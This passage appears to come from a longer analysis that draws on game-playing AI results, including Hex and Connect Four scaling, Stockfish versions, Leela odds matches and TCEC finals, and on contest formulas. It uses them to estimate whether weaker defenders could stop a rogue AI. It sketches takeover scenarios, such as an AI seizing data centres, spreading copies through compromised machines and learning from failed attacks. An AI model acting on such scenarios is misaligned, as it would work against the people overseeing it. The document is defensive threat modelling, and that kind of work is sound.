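| Poker: ReBeL and Slumbot | Rare in a single hand | Very large in a single hand | 45 thousandths of a big blind per hand | About 54% over 1,000 hands, 86% over 100,000 |

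The table can show how the rules of each game divide results between wins, draws and losses. Its Elo leads can't explain the win rates, because they come from the match scores. A 400-point lead in shogi also doesn't mean the same advantage in ability or resources as a 400-point lead in chess.

A conflict would resemble chess if it could reach a stable situation in which neither side wins, the weaker side could hold it there, and the defenders needed nothing more.

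Go is a better model when the sides divide a fixed amount of something, so that whatever one side fails to take goes to the other. For example, two AI systems might compete for control of the same data centres, and whichever held more at a deadline could then exclude the other. The gains from slightly better decisions would add up, and a narrow lead at the deadline would be enough to win.

A conflict resembles shogi only if the winner of each exchange can use what it captures. Conflict over computer networks is somewhat like this, because an attacker can use a machine it has broken into to attack others or to run more copies of itself. Defenders could make the conflict less like shogi by quickly disabling captured machines.

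Poker is a suitable model of a conflict only if chance plays a large part in each encounter and there is a limit on what either side can lose at once. A series of small fraud attempts might meet these conditions, since any one attempt can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to skill, and the better side gains only on average. If a single encounter could decide everything, the weaker side, whether attacker or defender, would have a real chance even against a much better opponent.

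Dota 2 is the least favourable model for defenders who start behind. A conflict would resemble it if early gains brought money, computing power or access that made the next gain easier, and if fighting continued until one side could no longer operate. The defenders would then have to stop the attacker before its small advantage in ability gave it a large advantage in resources.

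## How large a lead in compute or development time lies behind a win rate?

We can estimate the lead behind a win rate from results between unequal engines, but the answer depends heavily on the game. A Hex program trained with ten times as much computing power as its opponent wins about 95% of their games. In Connect Four, the same lead gives a score of only about 78%. In chess, Stockfish 16 wins or draws about two-thirds of its games against Stockfish 19, which came out more than three years later.

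### Ten times the training in Hex

To build the Hex ladder described earlier, Jones varied training compute by changing the number of layers in the network, the number of neurons per layer and the length of training. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Training them all took about 500 hours on graphics cards.

Many of the agents were weaker than their compute allowed, because their network was the wrong size for it or had stopped improving. Jones therefore took the best rating at each level of compute. On every board size, agents with very little compute play no better than random. Past a threshold, the best rating climbs by about 500 Elo each time compute increases tenfold, until the agents reach perfect play.

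A lead of 500 Elo predicts a score of 95%. Hex has no draws, so this is also the win rate.

Larger boards need more compute, but the same slope fits every board size. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed to improve on random play by four and the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so extra compute helps over a wider range in a harder game.

Jones also gives a rule of thumb that a player needs about twice the opponent's compute to win two-thirds of the games. The measured slope implies a slightly higher win rate of 70%, because doubling compute adds 500 × log10(2) = 151 Elo.

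### Drawing random numbers

The two-thirds rule matches a simple model that Jones credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If A draws two numbers and B draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest. Two of them belong to A, so A wins two times in three. In general:

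chance that A wins = compute of A / (compute of A + compute of B)

This is the strength formula given at the start, with compute in place of strength. A tenfold lead in compute wins 10 games in 11, or 400 Elo. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proved that the figure is exactly 400 for any continuous distribution the numbers come from.

Jones speculates that each Hex program might have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and that the side that picks the better strategy wins. Jones allows that the resemblance may be a coincidence. The Hex slope is also steeper than the model predicts, so extra training seems to help a Hex program more than extra random tries would.

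*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes playing strength as a number of lottery tickets, with one draw deciding the winner. In Christiano's model, each unit of compute gives a player one ticket. In real games, a player with ten times the compute may have more or less than ten times the tickets.

### The scaling exponent

The scaling exponent, α, describes how steeply playing strength rises with compute. Strength is proportional to compute raised to the power α, so if A has compute C1 and B has C2, A has (C1/C2)^α times B's strength. Neumann and Gros put this into the strength formula to get A's expected score:

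expected score of A = 1 / (1 + (C2/C1)^α)

In the random-number model, the exponent α is 1, so a player with ten times the compute is ten times as strong. If α is 0.5, a player needs a hundred times the compute to be ten times as strong. α equals the Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute divided by 400, so it is easy to read off a rating graph.

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens on a board whose quarters rotate. They repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. The exponent was about 0.55 in both games, which means a gain of about 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. For Oware, a game of moving and capturing seeds, the exponent was 0.37, but this estimate is unreliable because their largest networks did not learn the game properly.

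They calculated an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's Hex results and could not explain why it was so much higher than their own. The difference may come from the game itself or from network design, since Jones made networks both deeper and wider while they changed only the width.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found values of α close to 0.55 in a very different setting. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they trained agents on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They compared agents on the same set of game levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings rose by 241 and 224 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, so α was about 0.60 and 0.56. Lines fitted to small training runs also predicted the ratings of agents trained with 10 and 100 times more compute.

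The table applies the formula to several exponents.

| α | Where it comes from | Score with 2 times the compute | With 10 times | With 100 times | Lead needed to score 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | Oware | 56% | 70% | 85% | About 250,000 times |
| 0.55 | Connect Four and Pentago | 59% | 78% | 93% | About 4,250 times |
| 1 | Random-number model | 67% | 91% | 99% | 99 times |
| 1.3 | Hex | 71% | 95% | 99.7% | About 34 times |

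The exponent has little effect on the win rate from a twofold lead, but a large effect on how big a lead makes victory almost certain. Defenders with a tenth of the attacker's compute would score 22 points in 100 games of Connect Four and only 5 in Hex. A real conflict would have its own exponent, probably a different one for each kind of attack, and these games give little reason to expect any particular value.

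The formula also assumes that both sides use their compute equally well, which was not true of KLENT and AlphaZero in Go. Fogelson and colleagues account for this by using effective compute, which multiplies the raw amount by gains from better algorithms, data and hardware. A developer with half its rival's chips but a method three times as efficient is ahead by this measure.

### When more compute stops helping

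Extra training gives no advantage once both programs play perfectly. The formula predicts that a Hex program with a hundredfold lead will win 99.7% of games, but if both programs already play perfectly, each wins the games in which it moves first. On a 9×9 board, an agent can learn to play perfectly in less than three hours of training on one graphics card. Ratings in Connect Four also stop rising as agents approach perfect play, and Neumann and Gros excluded agents beyond the point where ratings level off from their fit.

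Chess is unsolved, but the best engines may play close enough to perfectly for the same effect to appear. The Stockfish developers report draw rates approaching 100% between top engines of similar strength, at least from balanced openings and with enough thinking time.

Some parts of defence may also have a ceiling. Once a filter removes nearly every dangerous particle from the air, a better AI can't improve it much, however far ahead the attacker is. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a far more powerful computer is no more useful for that purpose. They prove more generally that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, a developer whose compute grows more slowly eventually catches up on that measure, as long as that compute keeps growing exponentially.

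This helps defenders only when the task stays fixed. A program that can reliably beat today's attacker may still lose to next year's, and the theorem does not cover prizes that go to whichever system performs best.

More compute can also stop helping well before an engine plays perfectly. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that larger networks became weaker at Oware and checkers beyond a certain size. In both games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions come up unusually often in training. The large networks got better at late positions but worse at early ones, which mattered more for winning. Oware agents reached higher ratings with different training settings, so stronger play was possible.

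### Do self-play ratings exaggerate the lead?

As with AlphaGo, ratings from games between related programs may be inflated, perhaps because newer versions learn to exploit weaknesses the programs share. The exponents above could then be too high for a contest between systems from different developers.

As a check, Neumann and Gros rated their Connect Four AlphaZero agents without using any games between two of them. The agents instead played versions of a perfect program that had been weakened by adding different amounts of randomness to its choices. Ratings rose with network size at almost the same rate as when the agents played each other. Jones rated every Hex agent against a single top agent and got a steeper slope, 600 Elo per tenfold increase in compute instead of about 500, although the results were noisier.

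Neither check found any exaggeration, but Jones's top agent came from the same training method as the rest, and the weakened Connect Four programs all shared one strategy. Chess allows a comparison across a wider range of opponents. In the direct match described earlier, Stockfish 17 was 72 Elo stronger than Stockfish 14 from ordinary openings with 60 seconds each. Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list that also uses ordinary openings, puts the gap at 61 Elo for games of the same length. The difference of 11 Elo is small and could easily be due to chance.

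The announcement of Stockfish 18 gives a gain of up to 46 Elo over version 17, while the index shows a gain of 10 to 31, depending on the speed of the games. Biased openings probably explain the larger figure more than self-play does.

### Searching more instead of training more

A program can make up for less training by searching longer before each move. AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations, guided by its network. Jones trained the Hex agents with a search of 64 positions per move, then tested some of them on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

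An agent with a tenth of its opponent's training would need about 15 times as much search per move to play equally well. With a hundredth of the training, it would need about 225 times as much.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare a network for every position that might arise.

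This helps defenders most with decisions that are few and important. They could use 15 times as much compute to choose which weaknesses in a power grid to fix first, but probably not to assess every message that passes through a large network. The attacker can also search more, so defenders gain only if they use more compute per decision than the attacker does. That depends on how much compute each side has for running its AI, which can differ from what it had for training.

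Much of the strength of well-known programs comes from search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 3,055 when it plays from its network alone, which is more than 2,100 points below its rating with search and almost 700 points below AlphaGo Lee. A small chess network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rises from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, an average gain of about 320 Elo for each tenfold increase in searches.

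Extra search time adds less strength as the search gets longer. The Chess Programming Wiki lists results for the engine Komodo playing itself with twice the time. Going from 10 to 20 seconds per game added 144 Elo, from 20 to 40 seconds 133, and from 40 to 80 seconds 112. In Hex, too, each agent's rating eventually levels off as its search grows, so a badly trained agent can't reach every level of play by searching longer.

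A time limit can also cancel a lead in network size. Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four agents a fixed amount of compute per move, so larger networks could search fewer positions. Larger networks played better only up to a certain size, and that size was smaller when the limit was tighter. If a conflict requires very fast reactions, the largest AI may be too slow to use its full ability.

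Liu and colleagues measured something similar for AI agents built on language models, which are closer to the systems that defenders would use. They gave four agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, 14 open-ended programming and research problems, with up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. They compared the best solutions found at different budgets to get a rating for each budget.

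The baseline was to make many separate attempts and keep the best one, which follows the random-number model and gains 400 Elo per tenfold increase in the number of attempts. At small budgets, several agents improved faster than this baseline by building on their earlier work. At large budgets, all of them improved more slowly than the baseline, so starting again became better than continuing. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three attempts beat a single long attempt by 264 Elo and ten short attempts by 355.

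So defenders with a weaker model and plenty of compute could gain a lot by running it many times, provided they could tell which attempt was best. In this study, a program scored every solution. Defenders can test whether a software patch blocks a known attack, but they often can't test a plan for responding to a crisis before they have to use it.

### What a few years of Stockfish development are worth

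Development time is harder to convert into strength than compute, because progress comes from new ideas and testing as well as hardware. Stockfish is a useful example because its releases are frequent and dated. The announcements for Stockfish 16, 17, 18 and 19 report the gains in strength.

| Version | Released | Months since the version it is compared with | Elo gain | Game pairs won for each one lost |
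|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | June 2023 | 14 | Up to 50 | Up to 12 |
| 17 | September 2024 | 14 | Up to 46 | Up to 4.5 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 17 | Up to 46 | 4 |
| 19 | September 2026 | 7 | Up to 44 | More than 3 |

An intermediate release, Stockfish 17.1, gained up to 20 Elo in March 2025 and won nearly twice as many pairs as it lost.

These ratios leave out the level pairs. *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Damas Clásicas, 2025) quotes the full results of a test between a late development version of Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 17. The newer version won 773 pairs and lost 183, a ratio of 4.2, while 1,495 pairs were level. Stockfish 17 therefore won or drew level in 68% of the pairs against a version more than a year newer.

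Pohl's games against Stockfish 19 from biased openings, described earlier, show how results change as the lag grows. Each engine had 30 minutes plus 5 seconds per move. The wins and losses in the table are calculated from the scores and draw rates.

| Older version | Months behind Stockfish 19 | Elo gap | Won | Drew | Lost | Did not lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 7 | 29 | 13% | 65% | 22% | 78% |
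| 17.1 | 17 | 48 | 11% | 64% | 25% | 75% |
| 17 | 24 | 59 | 10% | 63% | 27% | 73% |
| 16.1 | 30 | 74 | 8% | 62% | 29% | 71% |
| 16 | 38 | 93 | 8% | 58% | 34% | 66% |

On average, a year of development was worth about 30 Elo. The announced gains between versions 16 and 19 add up to as much as 136 Elo, compared with 93 here, partly because the "up to" figures in the announcements come from the most favourable test. An engine two years behind had a 27% chance of losing a game, compared with about 18% if the two engines had been equal and drawn as often.

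Development time can also be converted into compute. According to the Stockfish developers, version 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. The two releases were 38 months apart, so software improvements had the same effect as doubling the computer's speed every 15 months or less. Someone who still had version 14 could have largely made up the difference by letting it search six times as long.

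This also gives a rough exponent for chess. If version 17's advantage over version 14 was equivalent to a sixfold increase in speed, the 72 Elo gap from ordinary openings implies an α of about 0.2, and the 164 Elo gap from biased openings implies about 0.5. Both values would be lower if the equivalent speed increase was more than sixfold.

Progress can be more uneven than an average over several years suggests. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first version to evaluate positions with a neural network. In the slowest games on Computer Chess Index, it gained 90 Elo over the version released less than eight months earlier. The next 135 Elo took more than five years. A team eight months behind could have faced a gap of 90 points in September 2020, but at the average pace since then, the same lag would have meant a gap of about 17.

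## How does the gap between engines compare with the gap between humans and engines?

The best human chess players are rated about 800 points below Stockfish, while the runner-up in recent TCEC finals was about 50 to 65 Elo behind the winner. If those gaps are taken at face value, the human would score about 1 point in 100 games and the runner-up 41 to 43. The human also needs far more help to get an even game. In slow games a strong grandmaster needs roughly an extra knight, whereas an engine three years out of date could make up most of its deficit with six times the thinking time.

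### Why the 800 points are only nominal

The smaller gap is measured from games the two engines played against each other. In the four finals from Season 26 to Season 29, the loser scored between 41 and 43 points out of 100, according to the forum thread where Uski discussed the latest final.

The larger gap, between humans and engines, is Stockfish's rating of about 3650 minus the 2853 that titotal gives for Carlsen, which is no longer his current rating. The two ratings come from separate human and engine pools.

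Ratings from different pools can differ by hundreds of points even for the same games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports more than 400 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen against strong human players who started without a knight. Leela's performance rating was 2582 when calculated from its opponents' blitz ratings with FIDE, the international chess federation, and 3036 when calculated from their ratings on the website Chess.com.

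Even with an error of that size, Carlsen would score far less against Stockfish than the runner-up's 41 points in 100 games. He would score about 9 points in 100 games if the true gap were 400 rating points, and about 1 in 1,000 if it were 1,200.

### How much extra thinking time would even the contest?

Humans and engines can be compared by thinking time, without a shared rating pool. When Stockfish 11 was announced in 2020, its developers estimated that it could play on par with the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time. The champion would have the usual time for a classical (slow) game, and Stockfish would run on an ordinary four-core processor. If the champion had two hours, Stockfish would have about seven seconds for the whole game.

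The developers did not report a match at those odds. Their estimate is also about slowing the engine, which is different from giving a person more time. A champion with a thousand times the usual two hours could think continuously for almost three months per game, but I doubt that would be enough to match Stockfish at full speed. People tire and forget, and they can't check millions of positions however long they have.

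Stockfish's developers reported in 2024 that version 17 had a sixfold speed advantage over version 14. This figure compares two engines doing the same job, although it isn't a match result either. It is a useful guide to how large a speed advantage corresponds to a small gap in strength, because the two versions were 72 Elo apart in games from ordinary openings, slightly more than the gap between recent finalists. A sixfold difference is between two and three doublings of thinking time, while a thousandfold difference is about ten.

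Extra thinking time can't always make up for an older design. In May 2026, Kovaci, in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, gave Houdini 6, which had lost the 2018 final to Stockfish, about 100 times as much thinking time as 20 newer engines. Houdini 6 played 30 games against each opponent and scored almost exactly half the points overall. Against Stockfish 17, it won 2 games, drew 16 and lost 12, a score of 33%.

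At a rate of sixfold every 38 months, a hundredfold time advantage should be worth about eight years of development. Stockfish 17 came out only about six years after Houdini's final and still won comfortably. The switch to neural networks in 2020 probably explains much of the shortfall. Thirty games are too few to measure the remaining gap well, but enough to show that Houdini was behind. Houdini lost only 12 of them, a result no human could expect against Stockfish from an even start.

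### titotal's games against Stockfish

Chess players have long evened out unequal games by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which they call giving odds. At knight odds, the stronger player starts without a knight. The amateur titotal, whose rating is estimated at about 1100, tried several handicaps against Stockfish 14, which had about a second per move.

| Stockfish started without | Games | titotal's results |
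|---|---|---|
| A knight | A few | Lost all of them |
| A rook | About 50 | First draw after about 20 games, first win after about 30 more |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins, 2 losses |
| The queen | 10 | 9 wins, 1 loss |

titotal won mainly by trading pieces. On the usual scale, where a queen counts as 9 points and a rook as 5, titotal began the queen-odds games with 39 points of material against 30. After both sides had traded off their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, so the lead had grown from 30% to 50% and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to attack with. Rook odds were much harder than two-bishop odds, although they differ by only one point. A rook usually does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had often won back most of the deficit.

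The samples are small, especially the four games with two bishops, and involve only one person. A more serious objection is that Stockfish is not designed to play from such positions. It searches for the best move against an opponent who replies as well as possible. When it is down a queen, every move loses against such an opponent, so its search doesn't particularly favor moves that set traps an amateur would fall into. Its poor results at queen odds may therefore be weak evidence of how well a strong engine could play without a queen.

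### Engines that learn to play with a piece missing

Leela's developers have since tested this by building versions for odds games, and the results are much worse for the humans. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained the network on games in which Leela started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play.

The developers also had to limit how far Leela searched. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps tune these versions, explains in a forum thread (Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*) that when Leela searches deeper, it rates its position as hopeless and picks the move that would hold out longest against an engine like Stockfish. With a shallower search, it can still choose moves that work well against people. The developers settled on about 20,000 positions per move at knight odds,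 which takes about a second, and only 800 at queen odds.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found a way to search further without this effect. Leela estimates how likely the opponent is to choose each reply. The new method freezes that estimate after a set number of visits to a position, so Leela keeps looking for better moves for itself while assuming that the opponent will keep making mistakes. In queen-odds games against a fixed opponent, Leela's win rate with the ordinary search rose from 23% at 100 positions per move to 35% at 800, then fell to 25% at 20,000. With the new method, the win rates at those three settings were 37%, 58% and 82%. Joshi reports that the change was worth about 150 Elo against people online.

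Specialised training seems to have made a large difference against grandmasters too. David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo by five wins to one at knight odds, with 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move, according to *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*. In 2024, the specialised Leela beat Aleksandr Lenderman at the same speed and handicap, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. These matches involved different engines and different grandmasters, but Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) allows a closer comparison. In March 2024, David Navara played six fast games at knight odds against Leela with an ordinary network, winning four, drawing one and losing one. That December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, drew four and lost six against the specialised network.

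The next table shows later results, all against Leela versions built for odds games.

| Leela started without | Human side | Human's time per game | Human's wins, draws, losses | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 0, 1, 8 | 6% |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 1, 2, 13 | 12.5% |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, practice | 10 minutes + 3 seconds | 1, 14, 62 | 10% |
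| A knight | Joel Benjamin, match | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 2, 5, 1 | 56% |
| A rook | Players in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9, 11, 39 | 25% |
| A rook | 17 players averaging about 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 5, 8, 18 | 29% |
| The queen (human without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second | 20–14 on points | 59% |

Caruana was second on the official world list when he lost 8.5–0.5 in January 2025. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Nakamura scored 12.5% that May. This was a good result, because other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

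The human's thinking time matters a great deal in these games. Before the match, Kaufman (2024) reported in the thread that Benjamin, a former US champion rated about 2470, had scored only 10% in his practice games. Benjamin then won the match 4.5–3.5 over eight slow games in January 2025, according to Kaufman, whom Blass (2025) quotes in the same thread. Leela moved in one or two seconds throughout, so Benjamin had far more time as well as an extra knight. Kaufman says that giving Leela much more time would not have helped it, because of the problem with deeper searches.

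Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that, at rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz against players from the top 50, but at 2321 in classical games against the weaker field in Jerusalem. Having time to think gained the humans almost 600 points. The report estimates that a classical match would be even for a player rated about 2600 at knight odds or 2400 at rook odds. The best players, rated around 2800, should therefore need odds of slightly less than a knight.

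In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero announced that Xiong had won a prize for scoring more than half the points over 30 games of queen for knight. He was the only grandmaster or International Master (one title lower) to score more than half at that speed. Several participants found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela would usually accept a repetition of moves while it was still far behind. They kept playing because draws would not win them the prize, but a defender who only needed to survive would have taken the draws.

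These results undermine titotal's figures but not the basic point that a player with enough extra material can beat a much better one. In blitz, a person now needs to be nearly International Master strength to break even with Leela at queen odds, so an 1100-rated player would have little chance. But Benjamin, with 10 minutes plus 3 seconds a move, scored 94% at queen odds. How much material a person needs depends on how well they play, how long they have to think and whether the engine has learned to exploit human mistakes.

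The last of these is the most worrying for AI risk, because an estimate of the resources needed to stop a rogue AI could be far too low if it comes from tests with a system that had not learned to fight from a disadvantage.

### How long did humans stay close?

The best humans were once in roughly the same position as the second-best engine is now. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. The rematch was the first classical match in which an engine beat a top human.

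For several years afterwards, champions could still draw matches against engines. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with X3D Fritz in 2003. But in 2005 Hydra, which ran on specialised hardware, beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5.5–0.5. Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, lost 4–2 to a newer Deep Fritz in late 2006, drawing four games and winning none.

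So the best humans could still draw a match six years after Deep Blue's win, but the period of close matches was over within ten years. In 2007 Benjamin started with an extra pawn against the engine Rybka, which suggests that organisers saw little point in an even match by then. The exact length of the period is uncertain, because these matches lasted only four to eight games and a slightly weaker player can easily draw a match that short. Marcogio9 thinks matches without a handicap had stopped being interesting by about 2004.

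The period ended because engines kept improving much faster than people. If the gap between them was near zero in 2002 and is nominally 800 points now, it has grown by about 33 points a year, close to Stockfish's recent improvement of about 30 points a year.

Different engines have finished second in the TCEC final since 2018, but each was within about 70 Elo of the winner because its developers were improving it too. Houdini was runner-up in early 2018, and by 2026 that version could not match Stockfish 17 even with 100 times the thinking time. Defenders whose AI stopped improving would fall behind in the same way, so they need access to whichever system is currently second best.

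### What a somewhat weaker engine adds

In chess, replacing the best human with the second-best engine raises the expected score against Stockfish from about 1% to about 41%. The chance of not losing a game rises from 1–2% to about 60% with the biased openings used in recent finals, and would be higher with balanced openings. If a conflict resembled chess in this respect, having a slightly weaker AI would be much closer to having the best one than to having none.

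Defenders would also have to let their AI make the decisions it is better at. In August 2014, Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, played two games against Stockfish 5 with help from an older version of Rybka. He played two more without an engine, with White and an extra pawn. In each pair he drew one game and lost the other. Both losses came after he tried to win instead of settling for a draw. The two games with Rybka are far too few to measure how much it helped, but they show that a person with a strong adviser can still lose by aiming for more than they need.

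A weaker engine would also make much better use of extra resources than a person can. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near International Master level but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. The child will probably soon lose a piece anyway. Even strong players waste much of the advantage. In Jerusalem, every player who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players with 90–92% lost.

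Leela's odds versions depend on such mistakes, and Kaufman says their moves would be worse against another engine. An engine 60 Elo behind Stockfish would make far fewer of them, and with an extra knight it would almost certainly win. People will probably start with far more money, computers and legal authority than a rogue AI. A somewhat weaker AI could allow them to keep that advantage instead of losing it through a series of small errors.

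## How does a win rate per game translate into the outcome of a conflict?

The outcome of a conflict depends on how many contests it contains, what ends them, and who tends to win each one. Defenders who avoid defeat in 80% of attacks have only an 11% chance of surviving ten.

Three of the chess matches described earlier show how much these conditions matter, because the winners' scores were nearly the same. In Chessdom's records, Stockfish scored 59% against Houdini in TCEC Season 11 and against Reckless in Season 29, and AlphaZero scored 57% against Stockfish 8. In the calculations below, the stronger engine represents an attacker and the weaker one represents the defenders.

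### One attack, ten attacks or a fight to the finish

Let a be the attacker's chance of winning a game and b the defenders' chance. The remaining games are draws.

Suppose the attacker wins each game with probability a, the defenders win with probability b, and the remaining games are drawn. If the attacker gets one attempt, the defenders hold out with probability 1 − a. If it gets ten attempts and needs only one success, their chance falls to (1 − a)^10. If both sides keep playing until one wins, the defenders win with probability b / (a + b), because draws only postpone the result.

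| Weaker engine | Won, drew, lost | Survives one attempt | Survives ten attempts | Wins a fight to the finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini (Season 11) | 2%, 78%, 20% | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Reckless (Season 29) | 23%, 36%, 41% | 59% | 0.5% | 36% |
| Stockfish 8 (against AlphaZero) | 0.6%, 83.9%, 15.5% | 84.5% | 19% | 4% |

Reckless has the worst chance of surviving one attempt or ten, but by far the best chance of winning if games continue until one side wins. Houdini's 78 draws help a lot if a draw ends the conflict, but very little if the attacker can try again. At Houdini's rates, playing until one side wins would take between four and five games on average.

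Defenders are likely to survive many attempts only if their risk of losing each one is very low. A 90% chance of surviving ten attempts requires a risk of about 1% per attempt, and the same chance of surviving a hundred requires about 0.1%. No runner-up in a recent TCEC final has had a loss rate near 1%. Leela lost only 10 of 100 games in Season 14, and at that rate it would survive ten attempts 35% of the time.

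### When the attempts are not independent

The ten-attempt figures assume that the games are independent, so surviving one attack doesn't change the chance of surviving the next. Real attacks may not be independent. Suppose the defenders have an 80% chance of surviving an attack because there is a 20% chance that their systems contain a fatal flaw, which the attacker would find at once. If they survive the first attack, there is no flaw, and they will survive the other nine. Their chance of surviving all ten is therefore 80%, rather than the 11% it would be if the attacks were independent.

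Variation between attacks can also lower the defender's chance of surviving all of them. Stockfish 16 avoided defeat in 66% of its games against Stockfish 19, so it would have a 44% chance of surviving two games if both carried the same risk. But nearly all its losses came with Black, so its chance of surviving a pair of games, one with each colour, is only about a third.

Learning changes the odds as the conflict goes on. Suppose the attacker starts with a 20% chance of success, as Stockfish had against Houdini. If its chance rises by two percentage points after every failure, the defenders survive ten attempts only 3% of the time. If the defenders learn faster and its chance falls by two points each time, they survive 31% of the time. Defenders who could halve the attacker's chance after every attack would survive ten attempts 65% of the time. More attacks would barely lower that figure,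 because the later ones would almost never succeed.

*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence on how human attackers learn. It studied repeated attempts to win research grants, build successful companies and kill people in terrorist attacks. The terrorism data covered 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations. The last failure before a success was better than the first, by measures such as the number of people wounded. It should have been no better if success came from independent chances, so the attackers were learning.

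Yet streaks of failure also lasted longer than they would if attempts were independent. Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which each new attempt reuses the best parts of earlier ones. Groups that draw on more than a threshold number of past attempts keep improving, while groups just below it stagnate. Both kinds of group performed about equally well on their first attempt, but by the second failure, the groups that eventually succeeded were already trying again sooner than the others.

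The study counted any attack that killed at least one person as a success, so its success rates are weak evidence about attacks on a whole society. The split between learners and stagnators is more relevant. An AI system would probably be a learner, because it can keep an exact record of everything it has tried. Defenders can also learn from its attacks, but only from the ones they notice.

### How small edges add up

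Stockfish won twelve TCEC finals in a row, from Season 18 to Season 29, even though it won only 27% of the 1,200 games. It drew 59% and lost 15%, and its scores in the finals were between 52% and 59.5%.

A match adds up many games, and luck partly cancels out in the total. Over n games, the stronger side's expected lead grows in proportion to n, but the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of n. If the games are independent, then

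chance of finishing ahead ≈ Φ((a − b) × √n / √(a + b − (a − b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the poker estimate. At Stockfish's average rates over the twelve finals, this gives a 97% chance of winning a 100-game match and roughly a two-in-three chance of winning twelve in a row. The true chance was probably higher, since playing each opening twice removes some of the luck. AlphaZero also won every one of the extra matches that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) describe in *AlphaZero*, including one against a newer Stockfish and one against a version with a strong opening book.

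Small edges also add up when both sides can absorb several defeats. Suppose a conflict ends only when one side has won k more contests than the other. The defenders' chance of winning is then

b^k / (a^k + b^k)

With k = 1, this is the fight to the finish, which Reckless wins 36% of the time. Its chance falls to 15% if a lead of three is needed, 5% for a lead of five and 0.3% for a lead of ten. Houdini's chance is only 0.1% for a lead of three. Reserves that let both sides survive defeats therefore favour the stronger side, unless the defenders' reserves are larger. A weaker side that needs to win outright has a better chance in a short conflict.

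### Contest success functions

Economists have their own formulas for turning unequal resources into a chance of winning, called contest success functions. They apply them to wars, lawsuits, elections and lobbying. The best known comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking, where people spend money competing for a privilege such as a monopoly. If the two sides commit resources C1 and C2, then

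chance that side 1 wins = C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

Jack Hirshleifer called this the ratio form in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) because only the ratio of C1 to C2 matters. The exponent m, called the decisiveness parameter, sets how strongly a lead in resources affects the result. A side with twice its opponent's resources wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 89% if m is 3. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that each side's chance of winning approaches 50% as m approaches zero, while the chance that the side with more resources wins approaches 100% as m approaches infinity.

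Neumann and Gros's formula for AlphaZero agents is the ratio form, with training compute as the resource and the scaling exponent α as m. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls a contest rich-rewarding if the exponent is above 1 and poor-rewarding if it is below 1, so Hex is rich-rewarding and Connect Four is poor-rewarding. In a poor-rewarding contest, the weaker side's chance of winning is larger than its share of the total resources.

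The formula for a conflict that ends when one side leads by k wins is also a ratio form, in which each side's resource is its chance of winning a single contest and m equals k. So a conflict as a whole can be very decisive even if each contest is close to a lottery.

Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the difference in resources matters instead of their ratio:

chance that side 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (C2 − C1)))

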